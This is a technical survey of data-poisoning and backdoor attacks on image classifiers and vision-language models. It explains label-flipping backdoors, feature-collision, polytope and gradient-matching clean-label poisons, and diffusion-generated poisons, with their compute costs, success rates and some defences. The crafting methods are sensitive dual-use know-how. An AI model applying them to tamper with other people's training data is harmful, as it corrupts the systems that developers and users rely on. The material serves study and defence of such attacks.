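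The attacker must also get the trigger into the test image. That is easy for someone who walks up to a camera wearing glasses, and impossible if somebody else takes and submits the picture. Even glasses were unreliable. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles in real sunglasses. To test each friend, they put photographs of the other four in the training data. For two friends, 40 poisons gave a success rate of 100%. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisons.

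### One backdoor for every class

An ordinary backdoor makes the classifier assign triggered images to one class, which the attacker must choose before training. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) built a backdoor that can make it assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They ran a public, pretrained surrogate model on 25 images per class and used the results to give each class a 30-bit code. Each bit records whether the class is above or below average on one feature. The trigger for a class is its code, drawn as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image.

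Similar classes get similar codes, so a poisoned image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for classes like it. To test this, Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number increased, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to more than 70%. Guarding only the sensitive classes would therefore not protect them.

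These triggers cover 3.8% of the image and are easy to see. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced them with faint noise from a network they trained against a public classifier. Training took 1 hour 44 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. They also tested the poisons on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches. The table gives average success rates over all 1,000 classes.

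| Poisons per class | Share of training set | Schneider and colleagues, coded patches | Random patches, for comparison | Lin and colleagues, faint noise | The same, on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 85.8% | 57.7% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

The abstract of *IU* gives 91.3% for the smallest budget, but its results table gives 72.0%.

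In Schneider and colleagues' own comparison, unrelated random patches reached 100% success with eight poisons per class, which contradicts their claim that attacking each class separately would require poisoning more than 10% of the dataset. The network learned those patches only late in training, so a victim who stopped training early would have avoided the attack. The coded triggers clearly outperform random patches only with the fewest poisons or with more classes. With 12,000 poisons spread over 4,000 classes, the coded triggers succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% for random patches. At 6,000 classes, the coded triggers' success rate fell to 47.3%.

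### False labels on untouched images

Many developers collect their own images and pay strangers to label them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that such a labeller can plant a backdoor without altering any image. No training image contains the trigger, so the attacker has to find false labels that change the model's weights the way images with the trigger would.

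Their method, FLIP, begins by training "expert" models on ordinary stamped and relabelled images and saving the weights along the way. From a saved set of weights *θ*, it takes one training step on a batch that includes triggered images, reaching *θ*(trigger). It then returns to *θ* and takes a step on the same batch without triggers but with candidate labels, reaching *θ*(label). The algorithm adjusts the labels to minimise

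‖*θ*(trigger) − *θ*(label)‖² / ‖*θ*(trigger) − *θ*‖².

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean images with their false labels would produce exactly the same backdoored model. In practice the match is imperfect, and the attacker flips only the labels that the algorithm ranks highest for flipping.

Flipping 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels (2% of the training set) made a 32-layer network classify 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer, while clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. A trigger of three altered pixels reached only 21.2% with the same number of flipped labels. Labels crafted for the 32-layer network transferred well to an 18-layer one (98% with 1,500 flips) but less well to a large pretrained vision transformer whose last layer the victim retrained (40%).

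Crafting the poison now takes extra computation. Jha and colleagues trained 50 experts for 20 passes through the data each, about as much training as five victim models that each make 200 passes. A single expert worked nearly as well and would cut the expert training to about a tenth of one victim's training.

### Finding the flipped labels

When an attack changes only the labels, a defender can only check whether each label fits its image. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that how well this check works depends mainly on which model's features the defender uses. They flipped 3% of CIFAR-10's labels with FLIP and compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. They scored the check by the chance that it ranks a random poison as more suspicious than a random clean image, so guessing scores 0.5. For an attack that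 makes the model classify dogs as cats, the score was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network that learned from images without labels. It was only 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, because training had already fitted those features to the false labels.

A related check compares each image with the average of every class. Dey and Islam used it to delete suspicious images and then retrained the victim model. They compared the results with those of SPECTRE, an older defence that FLIP's inventors recommend. SPECTRE searches the poisoned model's features.

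| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Dogs and cats are harder because some dogs look enough like cats for the false label to seem plausible. Even a model trained on clean labels classifies 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog images that could pass as cats among their neighbours, and no truck images that could pass as deer.

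The class-average check found only 1.4% of the flipped labels when the attacker chose flips that were likely to pass it. But those flips also made a weaker backdoor, with a success rate below about 30% even when the defender deleted nothing. The audit adds about 8% to the compute needed to train the model once. The main uncertainty is how much it depends on DINOv2 having been trained on everyday pictures like those in CIFAR-10. Nobody has shown that the audit works as well on medical scans or satellite images.

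### Current vision models

Vision transformers have proved harder to backdoor with small budgets than the networks of 2017. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a BadNets attack on 1% of the training set failed against two small transformers, and the researchers had to raise the budget to 10%. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) covers several kinds of trigger on a larger transformer. At a 1% budget, attacks on some models succeeded only 40–70% of the time, and smaller budgets generally failed. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) reports BadNets success rates from 50% to 87% across six datasets on a transformer of the same size.

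Results on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, are stronger. A blended trigger in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) succeeded 99.7% of the time on average over ten datasets, and 97.7% on classes the victim had not used when adapting the model. However, the trigger was visible, changing some pixel values by at least 40/255. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), BadNets succeeded 97.0% of the time on CLIP, but one fine-tuning defence cut this to 38.8%.

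The success of attacks on models that answer questions about pictures similarly depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a BadNets success rate on one such model, LLaVA, of 98.8% with 10% of the training set poisoned and 0% with 0.1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% all succeeded at about 5%.

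These budgets are much larger than the 0.02% that Chen and colleagues needed, but much of the gap comes from measuring them against the whole training set instead of the images with the target label. On CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, 1% is 500 images, or about a tenth of those with the target label. Chen and colleagues' 57 images with glasses were also about a tenth of the images under an average person's name.

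## One-image attacks by feature collision

The backdoors described so far rely on false labels and on a trigger in the test image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted attack that needs neither. The attacker chooses a target image for the victim's model to misclassify, then adds a correctly labelled picture of something else to the training data. In the best case for the attacker, one such picture is enough.

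### A dog with the features of a fish

Suppose the target is a photo of a fish, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photo of a dog, the base image *b*, and searches for the image *x* that minimises

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β* · ‖*x* − *b*‖².

Here *f* is the feature extractor and *t* is the target. The first term is small when *x* has nearly the same features as the fish, and the second is small when *x* has nearly the same pixels as the dog photo. The number *β* sets the balance between them. The search alternates between changing the pixels so that the features move towards the fish's and moving the pixels part of the way back towards the dog photo. The result is a feature collision, in which two images look nothing alike to a person but lie at almost the same point in feature space.

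The attacker needs the extractor's weights but not the training data. If the extractor stays fixed, training doesn't change the poison's features, so the attacker can optimise the poison without running any training. This avoids the two-level problem that made earlier optimised attacks slow. In the main experiment, the search took at most 1,000 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Making one poison therefore took at most about as much computation as training on 1,000 images once.

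### Why the last layer misplaces the target

To see how the poison works, suppose each image has only two features, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Ordinary fish lie around (−2, 0), ordinary dogs lie around (2, 0), and the clean model's decision boundary is the vertical axis. The target is an unusual fish at (−1, 3), far from most other images. The poison looks like a dog and is labelled "dog", but its features put it at (−1, 2.9), on the fish side of the boundary.

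Training now has to put this "dog" on the dog side of a straight line. The ordinary fish and dogs keep the line in place near the origin but leave its top free to tilt left. If the line pivots on the origin, it passes the target at a tilt of 18.4 degrees and the poison at 19.0 degrees, so a tilt large enough to put the poison on the dog side also makes the model classify the target fish as a dog. The target is not in the training set, so no training image counteracts the tilt.

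Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a public network trained on ImageNet. They kept the extractor fixed and retrained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 clean images of each and one poison image. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, while an earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The retrained models' median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

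The attack still worked every time with a perturbation bound of 2/255, a change far too small for a reviewer to see. But this success rate depended on an unusually favourable set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

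### Fifty poisons when every layer changes

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a small CIFAR-10 network they had already trained, rather than training one from scratch. A single poison failed in this setting. The collision exploits flaws in the early layers, which give the poison frog image and the target aeroplane image the same features. When the network trained on the poison, correctly labelled "frog", the early layers changed and the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs. The target's features stayed with those of the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

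To keep the poison and target together, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before searching for the collision. They used the same weighted average as Chen and colleagues did for their triggers, with the target at 30%. They also made many poisons from different base images, so that the network couldn't easily find a feature that separated the target from all of them. Training then moved the target's features in among those of the wrong class.

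With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. For aeroplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the 50 aeroplanes that the clean model classified correctly but with the least confidence. An attacker who can choose among several targets therefore has an advantage. On one example target, the attack failed without any one of the overlay, the collision search or the variety of base images.

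Fifty images are only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1% of one class. At 12,000 steps per poison, the number used for the single-poison attempt on this network, crafting all 50 would take only about as much computation as 12 training passes over CIFAR-10. The bigger drawback is that the overlay can be visible. At 30% opacity, a target pixel with the value 220 raises a base pixel from 120 to 150, almost four times the change that a bound of 8/255 permits. Shafahi and colleagues found the overlay often hard to recognise at this opacity, but some of their poisoned frogs did not look clean.

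### Surrounding the target

Feature collision transfers poorly from surrogate models. Two networks can classify images equally well but arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that is close to the target in one may be far from it in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also noticed that making a poison collide with the target on many surrogates at once left visible traces, such as a fish's tail in a photo of a hook.

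Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target lies inside the shape with the poisons at its corners. With three poisons and two features, this shape is a triangle. If a linear last layer gives every corner the same label, it must give that label to everything inside, so no single poison has to match the target.

The reason is short. Let *m*(*z*) be the score for "ship" minus the score for "frog" at the point *z*. The model prefers "ship" wherever *m* is positive. A point inside the shape is a weighted average of the corners *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, with weights *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on that are never negative and add up to 1. Since the scores are linear,

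*m*(target) = *c*₁ · *m*(*z*₁) + *c*₂ · *m*(*z*₂) + …

The sum on the right is positive if at least one term is positive and none is negative. The poisons can therefore lie much farther from the target than a collision would allow.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models classify frogs as ships. They used 18 surrogate models to craft five poisons for each of 50 target images. Only the last layer of each victim network was retrained, on 500 images, so the poisons made up 1% of the training set and a tenth of the ship images. Their Convex Polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight victim networks. Feature collision, using the same surrogates, never had a success rate above 50%.

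When the victims retrained every layer, Convex Polytope's success rate fell almost to zero. Surrounding the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once raised the rate above 60% for network designs included among the attacker's surrogates. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design was less like the surrogates'.

### Putting the target in the centre

Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on one graphics processor to craft five poisons for one target. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) found that about 15 of those hours went into searching for the weights *c*. Convex Polytope's objective also did not push the target deeper once it was just inside the shape, so a slight difference in the victim's feature space could put it outside.

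Bullseye Polytope gives every poison the same weight, such as 1/5 for five poisons. The attacker then only has to make the poisons' average features match the target's. This removes the slow step of searching for weights and puts the target at the centre of the poisons in feature space.

Equal weights also help when the victim misclassifies a poison. Suppose its "ship" minus "frog" scores for the five poisons are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, so that it misclassifies the last one. With equal weights, the target scores 1.4 and is still classified as a ship. If the last poison had 80% of the weight and the others 5% each, the target would score −0.4 and the attack would fail. Convex Polytope's weights tend to be uneven, and misclassified poisons are common. In one test, the victims classified only 84% of the poisons as ships.

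The table compares the two attacks on the same type of graphics processor. The averaging variant of Bullseye runs each surrogate three times with random parts switched off and averages the features.

| Layers the victim retrains | Poisons | Convex Polytope, minutes | Bullseye, minutes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 5 | 1,002 | 88 (averaging variant) | Bullseye 7.4 points higher, averaged over the search |
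| Last only, shorter search | 10 | 603 | 7 | 51.25% for Convex Polytope, 57.75% for Bullseye |
| All | 5 | 1,180 | 15 | Bullseye 18.25 points higher |
| All | 5 | 1,180 | 98 (averaging variant) | Bullseye 26.75 points higher |

In the first setting, Bullseye took 47 minutes without averaging. The times don't include training the surrogates, which Aghakhani and colleagues reused from Zhu and colleagues. An attacker without surrogates would have to train them, but could then use them for any number of targets.

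Adding more poisons barely increases the time Bullseye takes. In the shorter search, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons and 57.75% with ten. Most of these tests used a perturbation bound of 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25/255, and Aghakhani and colleagues admit that the noise was noticeable. With five poisons, reducing the bound to 0.03, or about 8/255, lowered the success rate from 42.5% to 33%.

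They also tried to make the attack work on an object instead of a single photo. When they crafted five poisons from five photos of a car, taken from different angles, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of photos from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than when they crafted all five poisons from one photo. This matters because an attacker can rarely predict the exact image a camera will take.

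A recent test confirms Bullseye's advantage and shows that the original perfect score was exceptional. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 500 poisons, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, against a victim that adapted a pretrained network known to the attacker. They ran 20 trials at each of three perturbation bounds from 8/255 to 22/255. Feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and Bullseye in 95% to 100%. Bullseye also succeeded in 30% of trials against a network trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, although attacks of this family usually fail against such networks.

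### How often the extractor is known and stays fixed

These attacks take little effort only when the attacker has the victim's extractor, or a similar one, and training barely changes it. Most of the transfer results above made the first condition easier to meet, because the surrogates had trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. Zhu and colleagues thought Convex Polytope might remain powerful without those images. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. In a shared benchmark that allowed the attacker one surrogate, Bullseye's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% against the surrogate itself to 10% or less against other networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, likewise say that attacks crafted on surrogates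 "suffer a severe performance drop".

Public pretrained models can spare the attacker this problem. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found large families of models adapted from shared base models. Text models were the most common, but the most downloaded model was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures. Developers can identify the base model they used in a model's public listing, so an attacker may be able to look up the extractor.

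Reuse of pretrained models is also common in science. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, used a language model to sort 4,656 natural-science papers that applied deep learning. They found that 1,833 of the papers (39%) reused pretrained models, and about seven in ten of those adapted a model to a new task. These figures cover every kind of model and don't show how many researchers kept the feature extractor fixed.

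Keeping the feature extractor fixed has become a reasonable choice because public extractors are now so good. The public vision model in *DINOv3* (2025) averaged 93.0% accuracy over twelve small image datasets with only a linear layer trained on top. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) used fixed DINOv3 features for five tasks with between 1,000 and 75,800 training images. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested the same approach on seven sets of X-rays, but with a small non-linear network instead of a linear layer. The guarantee behind Convex Polytope doesn't cover a non-linear network. An exact feature collision would still work if the network learned the poison's assigned label, because any classifier gives identical features the same label.

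The practice these attacks need is therefore common in current research, but nobody seems to have counted how many deployed classifiers use it. Researchers have mostly tested the attacks on older convolutional networks, often with 32 × 32 pixel images, so their success against a large modern extractor is uncertain. An attacker who knows the extractor must also get a poisoned image into the training set, and a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its own X-rays may give outsiders no way to add one.

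## Gradient matching and the fall in computing cost

Feature collision needs an extractor that stays nearly fixed, so it rarely works on deep networks that a victim trains from scratch. Two clean-label attacks from 2020 do work on such networks. MetaPoison approximated the two-level problem, which took a lot of computing time. Later that year, an overlapping group of researchers published Witches' Brew, which replaced most of that computation with a comparison between two gradients. Researchers still use Witches' Brew as the standard targeted attack on from-scratch training.

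### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, did not try to follow the victim's training to its end. They took a partly trained surrogate with weights *θ*₀ and let it train for only two steps on the clean images and the poisons together:

*θ*₁ = *θ*₀ − *α* · (gradient of the training loss at *θ*₀)

*θ*₂ = *θ*₁ − *α* · (gradient of the training loss at *θ*₁)

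The attacker measures the loss at *θ*₂ on the target image, paired with the label the attacker wants. This "target loss" is low when the surrogate makes the intended mistake. The attacker then traces this loss back through both steps to find how each pixel of each poison affected it, and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

Back-gradient optimisation had traced gradients back through 60 to 200 training steps on deep networks, with poor results. Huang and colleagues argue that a short look-ahead works better and takes less computation. They reason that most of the useful gradient comes from the nearest steps, and that a long look-ahead fits the poisons to one training run that the victim will never repeat.

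Poisons crafted on a single surrogate also failed on new networks, because they suited only that surrogate's weights at that stage of training. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at staggered stages, from untrained to 23 passes through the data. Each change to the poisons lowers the average target loss over all 24. Every surrogate then trains for one more pass, and any that reaches the end of the range starts again from new random weights.

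MetaPoison succeeded 100% of the time with about 25 poisons and no overlay on the fine-tuning task where feature collision had needed 50 poisons and a visible overlay to succeed about 60% of the time. The poisons' features did not lie close to the target's, so the attack did not work by feature collision.

To test attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues chose ten target images per pair of classes and trained six networks on each set of poisons. With a budget of 1% of the training set, or 500 images, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision scored zero in the same test. Perturbations were limited to 8/255, plus a slight colour shift. The success rate fell steeply as the budget dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog image occasionally worked.

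Poisons crafted on a 20-layer network also succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other designs, but poisons crafted on one of those designs did much worse against the 20-layer network. Poisoning 0.5% of the training images succeeded just over 15% of the time against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded images without public details of how it does so.

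Because MetaPoison optimises the target loss directly, an attacker can choose a different goal by changing that loss. In one test, the poisons were images of birds, meant to stop the model from recognising a particular bird as a bird. The attack worked on all 20 victim models when 10% of the training set was altered. Huang and colleagues compare this to people submitting altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system so that it will not identify them later.

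### Two ways to count the cost

Huang and colleagues report that crafting 500 CIFAR-10 poisons took about 6 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for six hours), or 5 if the attacker already had saved surrogates. They count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, against 12,000 for feature collision, and conclude that the two attacks need about the same amount of computation once the surrogates exist.

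That count is misleading, because each look-ahead in MetaPoison also runs through the clean images, which outnumber the poisons 99 to 1. A feature collision involves only the poison and the target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, converted MetaPoison's cost into passes through the whole training set instead:

(2 look-ahead steps + 1 clean update) × 2 for tracing back × 60 rounds × 24 surrogates = 8,640.

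To this they add the passes that bring the surrogates to their staggered starting points, 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 23. They give that sum as 253, for a total of 8,893, but the sum is 276, so the total should be 8,916, which is 0.3% higher. By the same measure, 500 feature-collision poisons would take about 120 passes.

The figures of 6 hours and 8,893 passes are consistent if each pass took about 2.4 seconds, which is plausible for a six-layer network and 32 × 32 pixel images. MetaPoison was therefore practical on CIFAR-10 with a small network. It was harder to run on larger networks or datasets, because the attacker must make thousands of passes over whatever dataset the victim uses.

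### Making ordinary training do the attacker's work

The simplest poison is the target image with the wrong label, which works because its gradient moves the weights towards misclassifying the target. A clean-label attacker can't use wrong labels. But an image affects the weights only through its gradient, so a correctly labelled image that produces a similar gradient will have a similar effect.

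Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and *g*ₚ the summed gradient of the loss on the poisons with their correct labels. Each is a list with one number per weight in the network. Witches' Brew alters the poisons to minimise

1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) / (‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖).

The dot product *g*ₜ · *g*ₚ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*g*‖ is a gradient's length. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The whole expression is therefore 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

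If a network has only two weights, with *g*ₜ = (3, 4) and *g*ₚ = (4, 3), both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine is 24/25 and the expression equals 0.04. When the victim takes a training step of size *η* on the poisons, the weights move by −*η* · *g*ₚ, and the target loss changes by roughly −*η* · (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) = −24*η*. With *η* = 0.01, the target loss falls by about 0.24, so training the network to classify the poisons correctly also teaches it the attacker's mistake, even though the victim never trains on the target.

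Geiping and colleagues match only the gradient's direction because its length varies enormously during training. When they also matched length, the success rate in their main CIFAR-10 setting fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Matching both was better only for unusually narrow networks.

Gradient matching needs less computing because it uses one trained surrogate, whose weights stay fixed during crafting, and runs the calculation only on the poisons, with no look-ahead step through the clean data. Unlike feature collision, it takes in every layer of the network, so the attack doesn't depend on the early layers staying unchanged.

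The attack doesn't need the victim's exact training set either. In one ImageNet test, the surrogate trained on a random half of the data and the victim on a different random half, which contained only about half of the poisons. The attack still succeeded in four of five runs.

Victims usually flip and crop images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation. Poisons crafted without augmentation succeeded every time against a victim that didn't use it, but only 32.5% of the time against one that did. Including random flips and crops in the crafting raised the second rate to 91.25%.

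### What the convergence result assumes

To explain why the attack can work, Geiping and colleagues also prove that every training step lowers the target loss if the steps are small enough and the angle between the victim's training gradient and the target's wrong-label gradient stays below 90 degrees. If the cosine of that angle also stays above a fixed positive number from some point on, training approaches weights at which the target loss is flat.

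Alignment at almost every step is the assumption that is not met automatically. The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, those of the surrogate, while the victim starts from different random weights and passes through thousands of others. The result also concerns the gradient of the victim's full training loss, and the attacker has altered perhaps 1% of the images used to compute that loss.

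Measurements on an 18-layer network suggest that the alignment does carry over. The cosine, averaged over each pass through the data, stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned set but turned negative after the early phase of clean training. Even with this alignment, the proof offers only a limited guarantee and is weaker evidence for the attack than the experiments are, because the target may not get the wrong label at a flat spot in the target loss.

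### The attacks compared from scratch

The table shows success rates against victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and wrong label and trained eight victim models for each.

| Victim | Perturbation bound | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
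| ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network | 16/255 | 90% | 42.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Six-layer network | 32/255 (16/255 for MetaPoison) | 86.25% | 35% | 78.75% | 52.5% |

MetaPoison was tuned for a bound of 8/255 with a colour shift, which may explain part of its weaker results. But five people worked on both papers, so they had little reason to run the older attack badly. For Bullseye and feature collision, Geiping and colleagues put the older objectives into their own crafting procedure. In the second row, these objectives worked quite well on a shallow network with a generous bound but failed on the deeper one, which qualifies the usual claim that they fail against networks trained from scratch.

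Gradient matching has little effect on the model's other behaviour, changing clean accuracy on the 18-layer network by about 0.1 percentage points. Attacking several images at once is harder. With the budget held at 1%, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% per target for two and 36.25% per target for four.

The shared benchmark on which Bullseye's transfer results were so poor also has a from-scratch category. Its bound of only 8/255 makes the test stricter, and its 100 fixed scenarios make the results steadier than averages over ten. Feature collision and Convex Polytope averaged about 1% success in this category. Gradient matching did much better, but its success rate was still far below 90%.

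| Surrogates used for crafting | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

MobileNet-V2 is a compact design for phones, and VGG11 is an older 11-layer design. Adding three more copies of the same surrogate did not improve the result on VGG11, but including VGG11 among the surrogates more than quadrupled it. An attacker who can't guess the victim's design can therefore use more computing time to somewhat improve the odds, but only by training on the right candidates.

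### ImageNet in four hours

MetaPoison required too much computation to be practical on ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning the dataset with it would take more than 500 GPU-days on their hardware. Their own attack took under four GPU-hours, about 3,000 times less.

The 500 days are an extrapolation, since nobody ran the attack. The four hours exclude training the surrogate, which the researchers downloaded. At the rate their estimate implies, about 80 minutes per pass through ImageNet, training a surrogate for the 40 passes they gave their victim models would take about 54 GPU-hours and shrink the advantage to roughly 200-fold. Few attackers would need to do that, because trained ImageNet models are free to download. For most purposes, then, the computation needed to craft a targeted attack on ImageNet fell from an amount only a large organisation could manage to about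 four hours on one machine.

The attack succeeded in eight of ten cases against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, with 0.05% of the training set altered and a perturbation bound of 8/255. Each case was tested on only one victim model because training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation.

That budget is about 640 images, and Witches' Brew takes all of them from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target image. The attacker therefore alters between half and nearly nine tenths of that class, depending on its size. Some of the other ImageNet experiments used 0.1%, or about 1,280 images, which is nearly all the images in even the largest classes. In one example, the attacker altered practically every image of a Labrador retriever so that the model would classify an otter as a Labrador.

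Huang and colleagues had already pointed out that with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class holds only 0.1% of the data. They therefore spread the poisons over several classes. On CIFAR-10, they altered images amounting to 1% of the training set in each of the ten classes, and the model gave a target image of a bird the attacker's chosen label 40–50% of the time. Spreading the poisons eases the shortage of images in any one class, but 10% of the training set is far more than an outsider could normally supply.

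Google's AutoML was a harder test because the attacker had to guess everything about the victim model. Geiping and colleagues uploaded an ImageNet set with 0.1% of its images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 32/255, four times the usual one. The attacker's intended label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs and ranked first in only one. This suggests that the attack can work on a commercial system, but all five runs used the same target image, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would succeed.

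### Easy and hard targets

Gradient matching works much better on some images than on others, and an average over a few targets hides this. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on a larger scale, against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They took 100 images of aeroplanes and tried to move each into all nine other classes, with a budget of 1% and eight trials for each combination of image and class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

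They could predict much of this from clean models alone, by recording how often each test image got the correct label during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the aeroplanes that the clean models classified most reliably, and 93.83% of the time on those they classified least reliably. Some of the easy targets hardly need an attack. For example, clean models gave one car its correct label in less than 3% of the checks.

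The gap between reliable and unreliable targets widens as the budget shrinks. For images of dogs, the success rates with 500 poisons were 96.3% on reliable targets and 98.8% on unreliable ones. With 50 poisons, they were 26.3% and 66.2%. In a separate test on ten of the hardest images, increasing the budget from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

An attacker who needs the classifier to misclassify one particular clear photograph therefore has a lower chance of success than the published averages. This is true even if the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's data, network design and training scheme, as Xu and colleagues assumed.

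### Spending computing time on better starting images

Witches' Brew starts from ordinary training images, and some make much better poisons than others. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generated the starting images instead of choosing them. They used a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by removing random noise step by step.

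At each step they used a classifier to steer the partly generated picture strongly towards the class the poison should belong to, and the gradient-matching objective to steer it weakly towards being a good poison. They then ran the usual attack on the finished pictures, within the usual perturbation bound, and kept the poisons that matched the target's gradient best.

The table compares success rates for the two kinds of starting image. All victim networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and each figure is an average over ten random pairs of target and class.

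| Dataset | Poisons | Perturbation bound | Ordinary starting images | Generated starting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16/255 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16/255 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8/255 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 8/255 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 8/255 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 16/255 | 20% | 80% |

On ImageNet, 100 poisons are about 0.008% of the training set and roughly a tenth of one class. An outsider could much more plausibly supply 100 poisons than 640. The gain is smaller when the attacker doesn't know the victim's design. With 100 CIFAR-10 poisons crafted on a ResNet-18, the success rate against a MobileNet-V2 rose from zero to 13.75%.

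The perturbation bound means less here than it did before, because it limits the change from the generated image, which was itself shaped to suit the attack. Some of the generated images visibly take on the target's colours, but they still pass as members of their class. Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated and 500 real CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes, and the participants correctly classified 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones.

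The attacker needs fewer images but more computing. Souri and colleagues give no running times, but they say that training the diffusion model and guiding its generation both take a lot of computation, and the procedure generates many more poisons than it keeps. They downloaded diffusion models already trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a private dataset, the attacker would have to train one, which would require most of the victim's images.

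### Targeted attacks since 2025

No attack has clearly replaced gradient matching. Han and colleagues still used it in 2026 as one of three representative targeted attacks for testing a defence. Newer work returns to calculating how the trained weights respond to a change in a training image, a calculation that gradient matching avoids.

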